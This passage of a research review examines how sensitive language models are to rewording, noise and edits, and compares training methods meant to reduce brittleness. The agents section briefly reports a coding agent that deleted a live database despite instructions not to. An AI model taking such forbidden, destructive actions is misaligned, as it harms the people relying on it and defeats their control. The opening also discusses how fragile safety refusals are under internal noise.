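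Random internal noise differs from a changed prompt. Rewording a prompt changes the input embeddings, but every layer still works as it did in training. Shahani and Scheutz disturbed every layer with new random values each time the model ran, which can produce hidden states that no prompt would. The noise also had no preferred direction, while a given rewording moves the hidden states in a specific direction. A model could therefore be vulnerable to noise but stable under rewording, or the reverse. The experiment suggests that refusals can be more fragile than other behavior, but it doesn't show that ordinary rewording weakens them.

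Shahani and Scheutz also conclude that deeper safety training gives no extra protection. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested the depth of training by teaching a small model to solve maths problems, not to refuse harmful requests.

### Stable but wrong

Low variance in a safety test is reassuring only if the model's usual behavior is safe. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research program run by the AI company Anthropic, separate these two properties. They split a model's error into bias, which reflects how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which reflects how much its answers differ from one another:

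$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". The table shows the split for one question. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1.

| Chance of a right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
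| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model in the top row is perfectly stable and always wrong. Its prompt variance would also be zero if it gave the same dangerous answer under every rewording. The other two models have equal variance, although one is wrong nine times as often as the other. A large share here doesn't imply frequent errors, and neither does a large share of variance from the prompt part.

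Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times, varying the random seed used to sample tokens. On GPQA and MMLU, they also drew different worked examples for each run. They did not reword the questions, so their variance comes mostly from sampling noise, with some from the choice of examples, and doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrases.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software tasks and questions about AI risk. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. In their February 2026 summary, they say their most robust finding is that variance dominates the errors on long tasks. Questions that take longer also tend to be harder, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher variance share, although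 accuracy was similar.

The models' variance share was larger on harder questions. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because in the table a lower chance of a right answer means a smaller share. On multiple-choice tests, the result suggests that the models' wrong answers were spread over several options instead of concentrated on one.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU overall. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget usually reduced the share slightly, and averaging several attempts reduced it more. Averaging is harder for a system that acts in the world, since it often can't undo one attempt before making another.

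These results give some reason to expect that short-answer tests will understate how much a model varies on long tasks. They don't show how much of the extra variation would come from rewording. Measuring that would require running each task several times under each of several wordings.

### Medical questions

Doctors and patients may describe the same symptoms in different words. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and another changed sentence structure. The table gives the BERTScore similarity between the models' replies and the reference answers, and the percentage of valid replies.

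| Model | Similarity, original | Similarity, synonyms | Similarity, new structure | Valid, original | Valid, synonyms | Valid, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 87.2 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 | 94.2 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| ClinicalBERT | 91.2 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| BioLlama3 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
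| BioBERT | 89.1 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

The declines are small, about 2 to 6 points, and the models specialized in medicine were no more stable than the general ones. Alkaeed warns that rewording can change diagnoses, and gives an example in which a model switched from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. The table can't show how often this happened, because Alkaeed defines the percentages as counts of valid replies, which may still contain the wrong answer. The similarity scores, as Alkaeed acknowledges, can also miss a single word that reverses the meaning, such as "no" before "chest pain".

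Some of the replacements change the meaning. In one example, "auscultation", which means listening to the body, becomes "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. The questions also come from medical exams, so the study doesn't test how the models' answers would vary with real patients' descriptions.

### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake into its later actions. A test that requires only one response can't detect this.

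*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typos. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers suggest that customer service allows only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on GAIA it can lead the model to run a different web search. If so, robustness to rewording on a tightly structured task is weak evidence of robustness on an open-ended one.

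Within GAIA, robustness did not vary systematically with difficulty, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest that it may depend more on the model than on the task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The disagreement may come partly from how the two groups measure robustness. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, which removes much of the effect of difficulty, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues require all 24 answers to agree. Like the accuracy spread, the ratio also misses changes on individual tasks that cancel out.

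In *AgentPerturb*, the closest thing to a test of prediction, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) edited 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work across several software applications). They ran ten recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their published figures can be used to check whether a model's relative loss of performance on one benchmark predicts its loss on the other, and whether accuracy on unedited tasks predicts it better. In the table, a positive correlation for accuracy means that more accurate models lost less.

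| Predictor | Result to predict | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon | 0.38 |
| Accuracy on Toolathlon | Loss on APEX-Agents | 0.59 |

Accuracy was the better predictor in both directions, but with ten models, chance could explain all three correlations. The losses are also imprecise. GLM-5.2 completed four of the 25 unedited Toolathlon tasks, and its loss was 56%. If it had completed three, the loss would have been 41%. A score this unstable can't predict much, even if the models do differ in robustness.

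Many of the edits also remove necessary information or introduce errors, which goes beyond rewording. In one task, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to a company. Xu and colleagues deleted a number from the agent's notes but left it in documents the agent could open. The agent neither checked those documents nor asked the user, and answered $2,097 million instead of $5,871.6 million. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an edited task that it had completed in its original form. Of these runs, 27 contained no remark from the model that anything might be wrong.

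Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues discuss an incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that testing the prohibition in different wordings could have given a warning. But they made this connection after the incident and had no earlier sensitivity score for the agent. An operator could test the idea by measuring each version's sensitivity before release, then comparing the scores with the failures that users report.

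## Does lowering measured sensitivity make models less brittle?

Training can make a model less brittle, but lowering its measured sensitivity doesn't reliably do so. Penalties on derivatives have helped with damaged text and adversarial images, but there is little evidence that they help with reworded prompts. In the clearest test of cause and effect, a researcher made a model's hidden states for equivalent prompts much more alike, but its answers varied as much as before.

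### Training as a test of cause

A measure can correlate with brittleness without causing it, for example because weaker models score badly on both. Training allows a stronger test. Researchers add a penalty $S$ on the measured sensitivity to the ordinary training loss,

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda S,$$

and check whether fewer answers change when someone rewords the prompt. The result says something about the measure only if $S$ actually fell and the comparison model had the same data and training apart from the penalty. The weight $\lambda$ also matters. If it is large enough, the model does best by ignoring the prompt, since a model that always gives the same output has a Jacobian of zero and no prompt variance.

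### Penalties on derivatives

JacHess, which Jukić and Šnajder introduced in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), penalizes derivatives in every layer:

$$S=\sum_k\Big(\lambda_1^{(k)}\|J^{(k)}\|_F+\lambda_2^{(k)}\sum_{d\in D^{(k)}}\|H_d^{(k)}\|_F\Big).$$

Here $J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$'s hidden states with respect to the embeddings, and $H_d^{(k)}$ is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of one number $d$ in those hidden states. The Hessian term reduces curvature, so the Jacobian stays accurate for larger steps. Because Hessians take a lot of computation, JacHess uses only a small random set $D^{(k)}$ of these numbers and estimates all the norms with random projections.

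Jukić and Šnajder trained five models on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases. They alternated ordinary training with steps that used 1,000 unlabeled texts and reduced only the penalty. They then replaced 20% of the tokens in the test questions with a marker for an unknown word. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the models.

| Model | Plain training: intact text | Damaged text | Loss | JacHess: intact text | Damaged text | Loss |
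|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 67.1 | 8.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 5.4 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 61.3 | 8.1 | 73.9 | 70.4 | 3.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 78.7 | 5.7 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.8 | 78.6 | 8.2 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 6.6 |

JacHess put Llama 2 ahead by 4.3 points on damaged text, but also by 2.7 points on intact text. For OPT-6.7B, the lead was at least as large on intact text as on damaged text. Much of the benefit is therefore a general gain in accuracy rather than in robustness.

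A simpler penalty, on the Jacobian of the logits alone, is more informative because it didn't improve Llama 2's score on intact text, which fell slightly to 86.3. Even so, the drop in score when the text was damaged shrank from 8.2 points to 5.9. The drop also shrank in the other three models, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Some of this improvement may not come from penalizing derivatives, because an ordinary penalty on large weights reduced the drop by up to 1.4 points.

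Neither penalty was tested on paraphrases or typos in this work. Deleting a fifth of the tokens can remove information the model needs, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model is brittle. Jukić and Šnajder also added random noise to the embeddings, and JacHess kept its lead, but its penalty trains the model to resist small changes to embeddings.

Yudin and colleagues penalize a narrower quantity, their limit on the norm of the softmax Jacobian inside attention. Their penalty, JaSMin, adds up the logarithm of this limit over all layers $l$ and attention heads $h$ (parallel attention calculations within a layer), using the worst position $i$ in each:

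$$S=\sum_{l,h}\max_i\,\log\!\left[p_{(1)}\left(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\right)\right].$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest attention weights. The penalty pushes each position to concentrate its attention on one token or spread it widely. A second version penalizes the ratio between this limit and a similar expression for the $k$-th largest weight, which favors spreading attention over at least $k$ tokens.

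They tested both versions on image classifiers, along with Specformer, an earlier penalty on the size of the attention weight matrices. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.1% | 13.1% |
| Specformer | 90.1% | 12.6% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.8% | 18.9% |
| JaSMin, ratio version ($k=10$) | 91.1% | 15.5% |

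JaSMin considerably reduced the spectral norm of the whole model's Jacobian, while Specformer barely changed its average. JaSMin also improved robustness more, and its ratio version did so without lowering ordinary accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that reducing the Jacobian norm makes image models more robust. However, the gains are small, and on a second image dataset JaSMin improved accuracy under PGD but lowered it under a simpler one-step attack.

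The ratio version doesn't directly suit most language models, because their first position can attend only to its own token, which makes the ratio infinite for any $k$ above 1.

### Training on shifted hidden states

A derivative penalty covers only small shifts around a prompt. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) introduces Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), which trains a model on larger shifts. LAP builds on the finding that Llama-2-13b-chat's reply quality tended to fall more when a request's worst paraphrase was further from the original in hidden-state space. The rank correlation was 0.36, so distance is only a rough guide to the drop in quality.

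LAP alternates between two steps. Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the model's loss on a reference reply when a vector $\delta$ shifts its hidden states at one layer. The inner step keeps the model fixed and looks for the longest shift that changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\ell(\delta)-\ell(0)|\le\epsilon.$$

The outer step keeps the shift fixed and trains the model to give the reference reply anyway. The limit on the loss is a proxy for requiring that the shift preserve the request's meaning. Because of this limit, LAP looks for the longest shift, not the most harmful one. If the limit holds exactly, the shift adds at most $\epsilon$ to the loss, so the outer step has little to correct.

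Fu and Barez tested LAP on Cao and colleagues' reworded requests. The table shows the worst-case win rate, which is the average chance of beating GPT-4's reply when using the worst wording of each request.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Paraphrases added to the training data | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
| Consistency between paraphrases | 3.09% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
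| Latent adversarial training (harmful shifts) | 2.04% | 1.38% | 2.50% |
| LAP | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

LAP's worst-case win rate was about 0.5 to 4 points higher than plain fine-tuning's. But consistency training did better than LAP on Llama 3, and adding paraphrases did slightly better on Mistral. The largest gain, on Llama 2, was measured on only 40 requests, so 4 points amounts to between one and two more wins. In a separate experiment in the same paper, LAP's worst-case win rate on Llama 3 is 4.98%, not 1.99%. That difference of about 3 points is more than five times LAP's gain over plain fine-tuning on that model.

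LAP may also improve replies in general more than it improves robustness. Fu and Barez further trained Llama 3 on people's preferences between replies. Starting with LAP instead of plain fine-tuning raised the average win rate from 24.6% to 31.5%. The best-case rate rose by 10 points and the worst-case rate by only 0.3, so the gap between good and bad wordings grew. The main experiments measure win rates but not the distance between the hidden states of real paraphrases, so they don't show that reducing this distance caused the gains.

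### Smoothing compared with altered text

In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) more directly compare smoothing a model's response to embeddings with training it on altered text. They fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions, then tested them with typos, distracting text and changed formats. R3F, a smoothing method, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalizes the resulting change in the output probabilities. For small noise, this penalty is roughly proportional to the trace of the Fisher information matrix. SMART is similar, but instead of using random noise it searches for changes that have a large effect.

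The table gives accuracy on the altered questions for whichever answer option the model handled worst.

| Model and questions | Plain training | R3F | SMART | Altered text in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC-Challenge | 26.4% | 26.4% | 22.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, CommonsenseQA | 28.6% | 28.7% | 30.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 49.0% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
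| Qwen2.5-1.5B, CommonsenseQA | 45.7% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 61.2% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 51.9% | 51.2% | 34.6% | 60.8% |

R3F scored within 1.5 points of plain training, while training on altered text added 9 to 17 points. Smoothing may still be useful, because the R3F models were also almost identical to the plain ones on unaltered questions, so the penalty may have been too weak to change much. Training on altered text also has an advantage if its edits resemble those in the test.

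Li and colleagues' own penalty uses a table of how much probability moves from each correct answer to each wrong one when questions are altered, with more weight on questions where the model's lead is small or negative. The penalty is mainly the table's spectral norm, plus a second term for stability. When they added it to the three existing methods, the measured risk fell in all 18 comparisons, and accuracy on the worst-handled option rose in 16. Without the stability term, the measured risk still fell substantially, but accuracy improved less. So even a measure that includes the lead can fall without an equal gain in correct answers.

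A different approach is to remove only the part of the change that harmless edits have in common. Let $\Delta$ be the change that a random edit causes in some part of the network. Its average squared length has two components:

$$\mathbb E\|\Delta\|^2=\|\mathbb E\Delta\|^2+\mathbb E\|\Delta-\mathbb E\Delta\|^2.$$

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, fine-tune models to remove the average shift $\mathbb E\Delta$. They find that this can efficiently improve robustness under some conditions but not others. One reason to expect limits is that opposite shifts cancel in the average. If half the rewordings push a hidden state one way and half push it equally far the other way, the average shift is zero and there is nothing to remove.

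### Conflicts between templates

Researchers can also train on several templates for each question and reduce prompt variance directly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a 2026 master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, compares several ways to do this. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose tasks and templates the models had not seen in training.

First, Sadrieh measured how much of the variation depends on the combination of template and question. Sadrieh took the gap between each question's best and worst score, averaged these gaps, and compared the result with the accuracy spread. In the earlier table of four questions and three templates, the average gap is 50 points and the accuracy spread is 25, so half of the gap comes from templates affecting questions differently, which choosing a better template can't fix. In the thesis, this share averages 54%,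 ranging from 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for most questions, to over 70% on tests of logical inference and word meaning.

Sadrieh then looked at how the templates affect training. The gradients here are with respect to the model's weights, not its embeddings, and show how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Gradients from different templates for the same questions mostly agreed, and averaging them canceled about a fifth of their length. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs, but with five templates and random signs the figure would be about 94%.

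Prompt-TIES resolves the conflicts in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of each template's gradient values to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values with that sign.

If three templates have gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for one weight, the ordinary average is 0.2, but Prompt-TIES uses 0.4. Prompt-DARE is the same except that it drops 20% of the values at random and scales up the rest.

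Sadrieh compared these methods with two that add a penalty. Consistency training (PPCL) penalizes differences between the output probabilities under different templates. Contrastive training (CoIN) makes the hidden states for two versions of the same question more alike than those for different questions. Its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{h^-}e^{s(h,h^-)/\tau}},$$

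where $s$ is cosine similarity, $h^+$ comes from the same question under another template, each $h^-$ comes from a different question and $\tau$ is a fixed setting.

The table shows results for the two smallest models. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording a reply reproduces in order. The variance is across templates for the same question and excludes questions where no reply scored at least 0.375 out of 1.

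| Training | Llama 3.2 1B: score | Variance | Qwen3 0.6B: score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates shuffled | 52.2% | 0.114 | 54.8% | 0.124 |
| All versions of a question together | 50.4% | 0.119 | 54.7% | 0.111 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0% | 0.067 | 54.1% | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1% | 0.063 | 54.0% | 0.056 |
| Consistency (PPCL) | 52.1% | 0.124 | 51.1% | 0.143 |
| Contrastive (CoIN) | 51.0% | 0.119 | 54.5% | 0.130 |

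Prompt-TIES is directly comparable with the second row, which used the same examples, batches and learning rate but averaged the gradients normally. Prompt-TIES had 44% lower variance for Llama and 50% lower for Qwen, so changing how the gradients are combined evidently had a large effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from choosing a sign or from dropping the smallest values.

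The size of the improvement depends on the scoring. If the average includes only questions that a model answered perfectly under at least one template, the reductions are 25% and 35%. Part of the extra stability therefore comes from questions on which the merged model consistently gave imperfect replies. When Sadrieh scored the probabilities of the answer options, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by only about 11% for Llama and 2% for Qwen. Prompt-TIES seems to have stabilized what the models wrote much more than which option had the highest probability.

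The advantage also largely disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, and suspects that merging doesn't work well on such matrices. But these models were also larger than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. Consistency training had the lowest variance in Llama 3.1 8B but the highest in Qwen3 0.6B.

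### Closer hidden states, same variance

Sadrieh also asked whether two measurements of a model's internal behavior predict its prompt variance. The first was the divergence between the model's output probabilities under different templates. The second was how much more similar its hidden states were for two versions of the same question than for different questions. The table gives each measurement's average rank correlation with prompt variance across training methods, using measurements taken just before the answer.

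| Measurement | Tasks and templates from training | New tasks and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between outputs | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Separation of hidden states | −0.23 | 0.06 |

Output divergence predicted variance well only on tasks and templates that the models had seen in training. The separation of hidden states predicted variance weakly on those tasks and templates, and hardly at all on new tasks.

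Contrastive training normally applies its penalty to the hidden state at the end of the answer. The text already contains the correct answer at that point, so the model can separate questions by their answers without recognizing that two prompts mean the same thing. Sadrieh therefore moved the penalty to the last token of the prompt and left everything else unchanged. Separation between questions at that token rose from 0.21 to 0.61 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 in Qwen3 0.6B. But prompt variance stayed the same or rose slightly, and the average score fell by 0.4 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen.

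This experiment isolates the measure better than the other text experiments do, because only the position of the penalty changed and the measure changed a lot. It casts doubt on the idea that giving equivalent prompts similar hidden states is enough to make a model less brittle. Liu and Chu's steering experiment had seemed to support that idea, but their bound also depends on the gradient norm. Training could therefore bring hidden states closer together while making the output more sensitive to the remaining distance between them. Sadrieh measured the similarity of the hidden states but not the gradient.

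### The cost of being less sensitive

On Llama 3 8B, consistency training in Fu and Barez's comparison narrowed the gap in win rate between the best and worst wordings from 46 points to 35, mostly by making replies to the good wordings worse. The worst-case win rate rose by less than 2 points, while the best-case rate fell by more than 9 and the average fell from 15.4% to 11.6%.

Individual answers can get worse in the same way. Sadrieh examined six cause-and-effect questions, chosen because ordinary training with shuffled templates had given especially variable answers to them. Prompt-TIES raised the number of correct answers from 20 to 29 out of 42. But when asked what happened after a couple got engaged, the Prompt-TIES model answered that they "took some time apart" under all seven templates, while the ordinarily trained model had correctly chosen the wedding under three. The variance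 on that question fell to zero because the model was now always wrong. Given how the questions were chosen, almost any other model would probably have looked more stable on them.

A penalty can also remove sensitivity that the model needs. Llama 2 scored 86.8 on GLUE without any penalty. With JacHess, it scored 89.5 when the heaviest penalties fell on layers that were already smooth, but 81.9 when they fell on the most sensitive layers. In BERT, penalizing the curvature of 50 hidden-state numbers per layer instead of 10 removed almost all of the gain. Jukić and Šnajder attribute this to excessive smoothing.

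Accuracy on the original prompts would reveal a model that ignores its input, but it may not reveal smaller losses of useful sensitivity. Researchers could look for those by pairing each meaning-preserving edit with one that changes the answer, such as changing the price in the shirt question. The studies here mostly report ordinary accuracy instead. There is some indirect evidence in favor of JacHess. With it, Llama 2's score rose from 69.1 to 74.6 on GLUE's test of whether sentences are grammatical, where changing one word can reverse the right answer.
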